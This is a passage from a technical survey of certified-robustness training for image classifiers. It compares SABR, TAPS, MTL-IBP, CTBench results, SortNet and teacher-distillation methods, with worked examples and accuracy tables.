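Verifiers also improved. The lab's MN-BaB combines branch and bound with constraints on several neurons at once. Ferrari, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*, point out that relaxations that treat each ReLU neuron separately have limited precision, so verifiers using them need many splits. In the example network from the first section, the joint constraint a + b ≤ 2 gives the exact margin of 1.5 without any splits. MN-BaB attaches a multiplier to each constraint and improves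 them by gradient ascent on a GPU. Any non-negative multipliers give a sound bound, so the ascent can stop at any time. MN-BaB raised certified accuracy by up to 28% on difficult networks and helped most on large networks with little regularization.

### SABR: intervals on a small box

Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, introduced SABR (small adversarial bounding regions). It processes each training image in four steps:

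1. PGD searches the whole allowed region for an input with a high loss.
2. SABR places a box of radius λε around this input, where λ is a setting between 0 and 1.
3. If the box sticks out of the allowed region, SABR shifts it back inside.
4. Intervals propagate this box through the network, and the resulting margins go into the cross-entropy loss.

With λ = 1 the box fills the region and SABR is the same as IBP. As λ approaches 0, it becomes adversarial training.

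In the example network, the true margin is 1.5 and the interval bound is −0.5. Suppose PGD finds the point (1, 0) and λ is 0.1. SABR then centres its small box at (0.9, 0), so x1 lies in [0.8, 1] and x2 in [−0.1, 0.1]. Both sums lie in [0.7, 1.1], and the estimated margin is 3.5 − 2.2 = 1.3. This is much closer to the true margin than the interval bound is, but it depends on which point the attack finds. If PGD gets stuck at (−0.5, 0), both neurons are off throughout the small box and the estimate is 3.5, whereas a sound bound cannot exceed the true margin of 1.5.

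### Why a small box reduces the error

The interval loss depends on the margin at the centre of the box and on how far the intervals spread around it. A smaller spread means less regularization. Müller and colleagues analysed how the spread grows from layer to layer.

An affine layer multiplies a box's radius by a factor that depends only on the weights. In an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the average factor rose from 4.6 in the first layer to 40 in the last. Because these factors multiply, the error grows exponentially with depth.

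For ReLU layers, the factor depends on the size of the box. A tiny box passes through an active neuron unchanged and shrinks to a point at an inactive one, so the average factor is the share of active neurons. A huge box spans zero at every neuron and loses about half its radius. Müller and colleagues proved that if the centres of the input ranges are more often negative than positive, the average output radius grows faster than in proportion to the input radius. For example, if three quarters of the centres are spread evenly between −1 and 0 and the rest between 0 and 1, a box of radius 1 leaves the layer with an average radius of 0.375, and a box of radius 0.1 leaves with 0.026. The smaller box's radius is a tenth of the larger one's before the layer but only 7% of it afterwards, and this advantage compounds over several layers. The assumption about the centres is realistic, since 64% of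 neurons in a SABR network and 74% in an IBP network were off for a typical image.

At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, SABR reduces the spread further. When a neuron's input range spans zero, interval propagation gives the output range [0, u], which SABR shrinks to [0, 0.8u]. The result is no longer a sound bound, even for the small box.

### What SABR gained

The best λ depended on the perturbation radius. Müller and colleagues used 0.1 for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 0.7 at 8/255. As λ fell, natural and adversarial accuracy rose, while the share of images that interval bounds could certify dropped quickly. Certified accuracy with MN-BaB rose at first and fell only when the boxes became very small. SABR's gains therefore depend on a strong verifier. Verification was still manageable because only 3.7% of neurons in a SABR network had ranges spanning zero, compared with 1.2% after IBP and 65.5% after adversarial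 training.

SABR's certified accuracy depended heavily on where the box was placed. On the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255, with λ = 0.05, SABR certified 61.0%. When Müller and colleagues centred the box on the original image, the score fell to 27.4%, and a random position gave 28.3%. Choosing the position with a weaker, single-step attack gave 58.2%. Letting the box extend beyond the allowed region raised the score slightly to 61.9%. Replacing intervals with the tighter CROWN-IBP relaxation lowered the score to 56.7%, so the paradox of certified training also holds inside small boxes.

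On the full test set at 2/255, SABR reached 79.2% natural and 62.8% certified accuracy, compared with 66.8% and 52.9% for Shi and colleagues' IBP. At 8/255, the published certified accuracies were almost equal, at 35.1% for SABR and 35.0% for IBP, and Müller and colleagues certified 35.3% when they ran MN-BaB on the IBP network. SABR therefore improved only natural accuracy at this radius, from 48.9% to 52.4%.

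### TAPS: intervals first, then an attack

Even with a small box, interval errors still accumulate in every layer. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training*, avoided this in the later layers by using an attack there instead of intervals. Their method, TAPS (training via adversarial propagation through subnetworks), splits the network into a feature extractor and a classifier. It uses intervals to propagate the whole allowed region through the extractor, which gives a box of hidden values. PGD then searches this box for the values that give the classifier the worst margins. Intervals overestimate the worst-case loss and PGD underestimates it, so the two errors partly cancel.

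Suppose the example network is the classifier of a larger network. Intervals enclose x1 and x2 in [−1, 1], but their actual values fill only [−0.8, 0.8], so the true margin is 1.9. Continuing with intervals gives −0.5, while a perfect attack inside the box gives 1.5. If the attack stops early, at x1 = 0.9 and x2 = 0, the estimate is 1.7, because the attack's error cancels half of the error from the extractor.

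The classifier must contain a nonlinear layer for this to work. If it has only an affine layer, each margin is a weighted sum of the hidden values, and a successful attack moves every value to whichever limit lowers the margin. Intervals use the same limits, so TAPS gives the same result as intervals. Splitting the example network after its ReLU neurons gives a box with a and b in [0, 2]. The attack moves to a = b = 2, where the margin is again −0.5.

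### Training both parts together

COLT had to freeze its early layers because no gradient passed from the latent attack back to the shape around it. TAPS trains both parts at once by means of a gradient connector, a rule for how much the attacked point moves when a limit of the box moves. For a point z between the limits l and u, the connector sets the derivative with respect to the lower limit to

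max(0, 1 − (z − l)/(c·(u − l)))

and treats the upper limit symmetrically. With c = 0.5, a point at the lower limit passes its full gradient to that limit, and a point a quarter of the way up passes half. A point in the middle passes nothing to either. With a smaller c, more points pass no gradient at all, and with a larger c, some points affect the limit on the far side. In Mao and colleagues' tests, c = 0.5 gave the highest share of correctly classified latent adversarial examples.

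TAPS also runs a separate attack for each rival class. An ordinary attack looks for one point with a high overall loss, and the network may classify this point correctly even though a rival class wins elsewhere in the box. TAPS finds the worst score difference for each rival i and combines them:

L_TAPS = ln(1 + Σ exp(max over z in the box of (f_i(z) − f_y(z))))

Here f_y is the score of the correct class, and the sum runs over all the other classes. On MNIST at 0.3, separate attacks improved certified accuracy slightly for larger classifiers. For a classifier with one ReLU layer, training with a single attack collapsed, while separate attacks gave the best result, 93.6%.

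The final loss is the product L_TAPS · L_IBP, where L_IBP is the ordinary interval loss. The product is small when either loss is close to zero, so the aim is for either TAPS or intervals to show that each image is safe. In practice, Mao and colleagues average each loss over a batch before multiplying, to make the gradients less noisy, and give the TAPS gradient five times the weight of the interval gradient. The interval loss is essential for certification. Without it, a network trained on MNIST at 0.3 had 94.5% adversarial accuracy, but MN-BaB certified only 17.5% of the images it tested within two days.

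### STAPS and the results on TinyImageNet

TAPS reduces the regularization from interval bounds only in the later layers, while SABR reduces it throughout the network. STAPS combines them by propagating SABR's small box, instead of the whole input region, through the feature extractor before attacking the classifier. It also replaces the interval loss in TAPS's product of losses with SABR's loss.

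The table gives natural and certified accuracy as published. TinyImageNet has 200 classes of small colour photographs.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP (Shi and colleagues) | 66.8% / 52.9% | 48.9% / 35.0% | 25.9% / 17.9% |
| SABR | 79.2% / 62.8% | 52.4% / 35.1% | 28.9% / 20.5% |
| TAPS | 75.1% / 61.6% | 49.8% / 35.1% | 28.3% / 20.8% |
| STAPS | 79.8% / 63.0% | 52.8% / 34.7% | 29.0% / 22.2% |

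STAPS made the clearest improvement, reaching 22.2% certified accuracy on TinyImageNet after about ten days of training on one GPU. On CIFAR-10, the lab's methods mostly differ too little to rank. Over three runs, STAPS averaged 62.7% certified accuracy at 2/255, slightly below SABR's single score. TAPS averaged 34.6% at 8/255, the same as the single IBP network that Mao and colleagues trained for comparison.

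The best split also varied with the radius. At 2/255, certified accuracy rose from 56.1% with no ReLU layers in the classifier, which is IBP, to 61.6% with five. At 8/255, one ReLU layer gave 35.1%, but two gave 33.1%. Mao and colleagues found signs that larger classifiers made optimization too difficult at this radius.

Both teams attribute their gains to more precise estimates of the worst-case loss. They measured this precision on small MNIST networks, where a solver could compute the exact loss. Müller and colleagues found that SABR's estimates were closer on average than those from IBP or a strong PGD attack, although many missed the true worst case. In Mao and colleagues' test, SABR's average error was about a sixth of IBP's, and TAPS's was about a fifth of SABR's. Yet TAPS had lower natural and certified accuracy than SABR on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, so precision alone does not explain the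 results.

### Expressive losses

In *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023) offered a different explanation. They argued that a good loss needs to be expressive, meaning that a single parameter, α, raises it continuously from the adversarial loss at α = 0 to the interval loss at α = 1. SABR's loss meets this definition, with λ as α.

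Much simpler losses qualify too. Let m_adv be the margins at the point an attack finds, and m_IBP the interval bounds on the margins over the whole region. CC-IBP mixes the margins and then computes the loss:

L_CC = L((1 − α)·m_adv + α·m_IBP)

MTL-IBP computes two losses and mixes them:

L_MTL = (1 − α)·L(m_adv) + α·L(m_IBP)

A third variant, Exp-IBP, multiplies the two losses after raising them to the powers 1 − α and α. None of the three needs a small box, a split network or a gradient connector. MTL-IBP resembles the mixture Gowal and colleagues used for IBP, but it replaces the loss on the original image with the loss under attack and keeps α constant.

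In the example network with α = 0.1, CC-IBP gives 0.9 · 1.5 + 0.1 · (−0.5) = 1.3, the same as SABR. The two agree here for every α, since both give 1.5 − 2α when the attack finds (1, 0). MTL-IBP puts more weight on the interval bound. With the two-class cross-entropy loss, ln(1 + e^(−m)), CC-IBP has a loss of 0.241, while MTL-IBP has a loss of 0.279, equivalent to a margin of about 1.1.

De Palma and colleagues used the same seven-layer architecture as SABR and TAPS. Their results appear below with the best previously published SABR scores. The SABR scores for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and TinyImageNet come from a network twice as wide.

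| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SABR, best published | 79.9% / 63.3% | 52.4% / 35.1% | 29.0% / 21.4% |
| CC-IBP | 80.1% / 63.8% | 53.7% / 35.3% | 38.6% / 26.4% |
| MTL-IBP | 80.1% / 63.2% | 53.4% / 35.4% | 37.6% / 26.1% |
| Exp-IBP | 80.6% / 61.7% | 54.0% / 35.0% | 38.7% / 26.2% |

The simple mixtures matched SABR and STAPS on CIFAR-10 and clearly beat them on TinyImageNet, where CC-IBP gained almost ten points of natural accuracy and four points of certified accuracy over STAPS. But when De Palma and colleagues tuned SABR on TinyImageNet, it came close to their own methods. Much of the apparent gain there therefore came from tuning and training details, not the form of the loss. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, all these methods trailed SortNet, an architecture that limits how much its outputs can change. SortNet had 54.8% natural and 40.4% certified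 accuracy.

The best α varied greatly. For CC-IBP on CIFAR-10, an α near 0.5 gave the best tradeoff at radius 8/255, but at 2/255 the best value was near 0.01, which makes the interval bound only a hundredth of the mixture. A larger α helps at larger radii because branch and bound is less effective there.

De Palma and colleagues also tested whether closer estimates of the worst-case loss produce better networks. They trained CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and SABR on 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images and kept the rest for validation. Since they could not feasibly compute the exact worst-case loss, they ran branch and bound for 15 seconds on each margin and used the resulting loss as a reference. At 2/255, the networks with the lowest sum of ordinary and reference loss came from settings that overestimated the reference, even though other settings matched it more closely. The reference is never below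 the true worst-case loss, so these settings overestimated that too. At 8/255, the best settings underestimated the reference, but this is weaker evidence because the reference itself may be too high.

For the scores in the table, however, De Palma and colleagues tuned their methods on the evaluation images, which they say appears to be standard practice in the field. This can inflate the results, and differences of a few tenths of a point may reflect how thoroughly each group searched for good settings.

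## CTBench and the dispute over what certificates cost in accuracy (2024–2026)

By 2024, published scores for certified training came from different code, training schedules and verifiers, and many claimed advances were smaller than one percentage point. The SRI Lab built CTBench to compare the methods under common conditions. Mao and colleagues used it to retrain IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR, TAPS, STAPS and MTL-IBP, as well as two adversarial training methods, PGD and the stronger EDAC.

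### One code base, one network, one verifier

Every method in CTBench trains CNN7, a seven-layer convolutional network with more than 10 million parameters, and MN-BaB certifies the result. The loss has the same form throughout:

(1 − w)·L(natural) + w·L(robust) + regularization terms

Only the robust term depends on the method. All runs use one fixed random seed, whereas earlier papers reported the best of three.

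Mao and colleagues also fixed two faults in how earlier code handled batch normalization. When a batch did not fit into memory, the code processed it in parts and normalized each part with its own statistics, which are noisier than those of the whole batch. The code also used long-run averages for the attack but the current batch's statistics for the natural loss, so the network effectively changed between two terms of the same loss. CTBench uses the statistics of the full current batch throughout. This allowed w to be set below 1, which considerably raised both natural and certified accuracy at small radii.

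The tuned settings included a penalty on large weights, which the researchers adjusted until training and validation accuracy roughly matched. For IBP on MNIST at 0.3, the published certified accuracy was 93.10%. The same settings gave 93.18% in the new code, and tuning raised this to 93.80%. Tuning therefore raised accuracy more than the repairs did in this case, though Mao and colleagues caution that the two effects cannot be fully separated.

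### What remained of the ranking

The table gives natural and certified accuracy in CTBench.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.3% / – | 91.3% / – | 48.0% / – |
| PGD | 88.7% / about 0 | 78.7% / about 0 | 46.8% / about 0 |
| IBP | 67.5% / 56.0% | 48.5% / 35.3% | 26.8% / 19.8% |
| SABR | 77.9% / 63.6% | 52.7% / 35.3% | 30.6% / 21.0% |
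| STAPS | 77.1% / 64.2% | 51.5% / 35.1% | 30.6% / 22.3% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8% / 64.4% | 54.3% / 35.4% | 36.0% / 27.7% |

Better baselines shrank the advantage of newer methods, especially at large radii. On MNIST at 0.3, the published results left 6.90% of images uncertified with IBP and 6.38% with the best method, so IBP's certified error was 8.15% higher in relative terms. In Mao and colleagues' runs, the figures were 6.20% and 6.05%, a gap of 15 images out of 10,000, which made IBP's error only 2.48% higher. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, MTL-IBP's certified accuracy was just 0.13 percentage points above IBP's. The newer losses still help at small radii, since MTL-IBP led by more than eight points at 2/255.

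CTBench measured regularization by propagation tightness, with lower tightness meaning less regularization. At the smaller radii on MNIST and CIFAR-10, certified accuracy rose steadily as tightness fell, and the best networks had a tightness close to zero. At the larger radii there was no clear relationship, and networks of similar tightness could differ significantly in certified accuracy. Reducing regularization thus reliably improves certified training only at small radii.

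The methods also fail on many of the same images. On MNIST at 0.3, all six certified-training methods failed to certify the same 452 of the 10,000 test images, and all six certified another 9,180. If their failures were independent, the expected counts would be zero and 6,816. Mao and colleagues suggest that some images are inherently harder to certify, and that training might improve if it introduced images in order of difficulty.

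### Comparing fronts instead of single scores

Most of these methods have a setting that trades natural accuracy for certified accuracy, such as SABR's box size or MTL-IBP's mixing weight. CTBench tuned for certified accuracy and reported one network per method. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) compared Pareto fronts instead. A network is on the front if no other network found is at least as good on both measures and better on one.

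An optimizer searched for each front by modelling how the settings affected the two accuracies and choosing which settings to try next. It ran three searches for each method on each benchmark, with 100 training runs per search. Fast, incomplete verifiers scored the candidates, and a complete verifier, α,β-CROWN, then tested networks from the front.

The searches found better settings for most methods. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN-IBP's natural accuracy rose from 67.6% in CTBench to 76.3%, and its certified accuracy rose from 57.1% to 60.9%. On TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP gained almost four points of natural and three points of certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues attribute part of the improvement in IBP and CROWN-IBP to the gradual shift from ordinary to worst-case loss, which Gowal and colleagues had used in 2018 and later work had dropped.

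At the small radii, SABR gave the highest natural accuracy and MTL-IBP the highest certified accuracy. At 8/255, all four methods tested contributed to the combined front and differed only modestly. Certified accuracy at this radius had barely changed after years of new training losses. One IBP network reached 51.0% natural and 35.4% certified accuracy, and one MTL-IBP network reached 54.2% and 35.3%.

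CTBench reported a particularly low certified accuracy for SABR on TinyImageNet, 20.96%. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, reached an average of 26.46% with the same method, and Kaulen and colleagues found a SABR network with 28.86%. Box size probably explains much of the gap. Mao and colleagues mostly kept the box sizes from the literature and otherwise only enlarged them, while De Palma used boxes with only 0.004 times the full radius. A common code base therefore did not guarantee that every method was tuned equally well.

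CTBench also tuned on the evaluation images, as is usual in the field, and so did Kaulen and colleagues and De Palma in their main experiments. Kaulen and colleagues measured the effect by repeating their CIFAR-10 searches with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning. The resulting fronts were worse on the test set in every comparison at 2/255 and in almost every one at 8/255. Some of the drop may come from having fewer images to train on, but they conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated performance. When they retrained the selected networks with three random seeds, standard deviations reached 0.5 points, more than many of the gaps between methods.

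### How much accuracy a proof costs

CTBench separates the natural accuracy lost to adversarial training from the further loss due to certified training. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, adversarial training lowers natural accuracy by 2.6 points compared with standard training, and MTL-IBP lowers it by another 9.9. At 8/255 the losses are 12.6 and 24.4 points. In both cases, most of the loss therefore comes from making robustness provable. On MNIST at 0.1, natural accuracy barely changes, from 99.5% with standard training to 99.2% with MTL-IBP.

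Müller and colleagues hoped that better losses such as SABR would ease this tradeoff. In CTBench, SABR eased it at 2/255, where its natural accuracy was ten points higher than IBP's and its certified accuracy almost eight points higher. At 8/255, SABR again noticeably improved only natural accuracy.

De Bartolomeis and colleagues made a stronger objection in 2023, arguing that training with convex relaxations lowers even robust accuracy. We can test this claim with the adversarial accuracies that Mao and colleagues report. They ran AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, on the adversarially trained networks, and a PGD attack plus MN-BaB's own search for counterexamples on the other networks. They consider the two methods about equally strong.

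| Setting | PGD | EDAC | Best certified-training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 98.6% (TAPS) |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.8% | 95.0% | 94.7% (TAPS) |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 72.4% | 72.4% | 67.7% (MTL-IBP) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.9% | 42.5% | 36.1% (SABR) |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 33.2% | 33.2% | 28.5% (MTL-IBP) |

EDAC beats certified training at the two larger radii, which supports the objection even though certified training beats PGD there. The PGD result at 8/255 is also unusually weak. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports 42.6% for PGD on the same architecture, with a different optimizer and 30 passes over the data instead of CTBench's 240. The objection therefore holds on colour photographs for all the methods in CTBench, by about five to six points. On digits, the difference is below half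 a point.

De Palma and colleagues reported in 2025 that certified training can improve empirical robustness, so it may still help networks that only need to withstand attacks. One possible reason is that it leaves fewer neurons that switch on or off within the perturbation radius, which makes the loss smoother and easier to search. On MNIST at radius 0.1, Mao and colleagues found about a third as many such neurons after IBP as after EDAC.

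The number of certificates adversarial training yields is less certain than CTBench suggests. The "about 0" in CTBench means that MN-BaB certified none of the first ten test images within 1,000 seconds each. De Palma tested adversarially trained networks on 500 images each and certified 17.4% for TinyImageNet, 1.2% for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and none for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. If the true rate were 17.4%, a test of ten images would yield no certificates about 15% of the time. The 500 images were somewhat easier than average, since a certified network scored 32.6% on them and 27.9% on the full set. Even so, adversarial training at a very small radius can produce a meaningful number of certificates.

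### Whether the architecture is the limit

SortNet, which Bohang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2022, has the highest certified accuracy in these comparisons at 8/255. It replaces ordinary ReLU layers with layers that make the whole network 1-Lipschitz, meaning that if no input value changes by more than ε, no class score changes by more than ε. The margin between the top two scores can then shrink by at most 2ε, so a margin above 2ε proves the prediction robust without any relaxation.

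SortNet's 40.4% certified accuracy at 8/255 is about five points above that of ReLU networks with similar natural accuracy. De Palma takes this as a sign that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at this radius. Many losses also converge on the same certified accuracy, which supports this view. However, SortNet leads only at large radii and is far behind at small ones, with 56.9% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 18.2% on TinyImageNet. ReLU networks are probably not limited in principle, since Baader and colleagues proved in 2020 that ReLU networks with nearly exact interval bounds exist if their size is unrestricted, but practical size and training remain possible obstacles.

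Another alternative, randomized smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of an input and gives a certificate that holds with high probability. It does worse under this kind of perturbation. Mao and colleagues cite a recent version whose best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 52.0% at 2/255 and 14.6% at 8/255.

### What a certificate is worth

Cullen and colleagues argued in a 2025 position paper that certified robustness does not yet amount to security. De Palma acknowledges that certificates for a fixed radius generally guarantee nothing about other kinds of change, or about inputs very different from the training data. He adds that branch and bound is too slow to check each input in a real-time system. In Mao and colleagues' tests on corrupted digits, certified training improved accuracy for some corruptions but reduced it for others, such as changes in brightness.

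Within its scope, though, a certificate holds against attacks that nobody has invented yet, which adversarial accuracy does not guarantee. Whether this justifies the loss of natural accuracy depends on how well the perturbation radius matches the changes an attacker could make.

### Learning from adversarially trained teachers

Adversarially trained networks are more accurate but hard to certify, so two methods from 2026 use them as teachers. In this form of knowledge distillation, a student network learns to imitate the teacher. Both have the same architecture, and the teacher's weights stay fixed.

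De Palma's method, CC-Dist, adds a distillation term to the CC-IBP loss. The term compares features, which are the neuron values just before the last layer. For each feature it computes two mixed limits:

lower = (1 − α)·h_adv + α·h_low
upper = (1 − α)·h_adv + α·h_high

Here h_adv is the student's feature on the attacked image, and h_low and h_high are its interval bounds. The penalty is the larger squared distance from either limit to the teacher's feature on the original image, summed over all features. Suppose the teacher's feature is 1, the student's is 0.8 under attack, and its interval is [0, 3]. With α = 0.1, the limits are 0.72 and 1.02 and the penalty is about 0.08. With α = 0.5, they are 0.4 and 1.9 and the penalty is 0.81. A larger α therefore penalizes wide intervals more heavily.

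Over six runs on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CC-Dist improved on CC-IBP's average natural accuracy, from 79.8% to 81.6%, and its certified accuracy, from 63.5% to 64.4%. On TinyImageNet, natural accuracy rose by 2.6 points and certified accuracy by 1.2. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, natural accuracy rose by one point, but the change in certified accuracy was within the margin of error. Distillation also brought adversarial accuracy to within 2.6 points of the teachers' on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and within 1.9 points on TinyImageNet.

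AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, uses the teacher's output probabilities instead of its features. Its loss is

(1 − α)·KL(teacher on the original image ‖ student on the attacked image) + α·L_IBP

where KL measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. This resembles MTL-IBP, but the teacher's probabilities replace the correct label in the adversarial part. With an ordinary label, a larger margin always lowers the loss, so training never stops pushing the margin up. With a teacher, the best margin is finite. If the teacher gives one class a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, the best score difference between them is ln 9, or about 2.2. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the loss smoother. The interval part does not involve the teacher.

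The next table compares natural and certified accuracy in the recent experiments. The CC-Dist scores are averages over six runs, and each of the others comes from a single network.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SABR (Kaulen and colleagues) | 82.0% / 64.1% | 54.9% / 35.0% | 40.6% / 28.9% |
| MTL-IBP (Kaulen and colleagues) | 79.9% / 64.5% | 54.2% / 35.3% | 39.8% / 30.7% |
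| CC-Dist (De Palma) | 81.6% / 64.4% | 55.2% / 35.1% | 43.9% / 27.6% |
| AD-CERT (Melis and colleagues) | 79.2% / 65.1% | 53.7% / 35.8% | 40.1% / 28.2% |
| SortNet | 67.7% / 56.9% | 54.8% / 40.4% | 25.7% / 18.2% |

No method is best in every setting. AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy in the table at 2/255, but only by about half a point. On TinyImageNet, well-tuned MTL-IBP has higher certified accuracy than either distillation method, while CC-Dist has the highest natural accuracy. It is therefore unclear how much distillation would add to a baseline tuned equally thoroughly.

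The two distillation papers also report different results for CC-Dist. When Melis and colleagues retrained it in CTBench's code, using AD-CERT's settings and the same teachers for both methods, its certified accuracy was 59.8% at 2/255, compared with 65.2% for AD-CERT. On TinyImageNet it was 23.6%, four points lower than in De Palma's experiments. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that further tuning might reduce the gap. The most important shared settings matched De Palma's, so they identify the teacher as the main remaining difference.

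The teacher is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Melis and colleagues compared different teachers only at 8/255, where CC-Dist's certified accuracy varied by about one point. At 2/255, De Palma found that even a teacher without adversarial training lowered the student's certified accuracy only from 64.6% to 62.5%. In the rerun, natural and adversarial accuracy stayed within a point of De Palma's averages, so the network was about as accurate but harder to verify. The code bases also handle batch normalization differently, and De Palma used a different verifier. No experiment has yet changed these factors one at a time, so the cause of the gap is still unknown.
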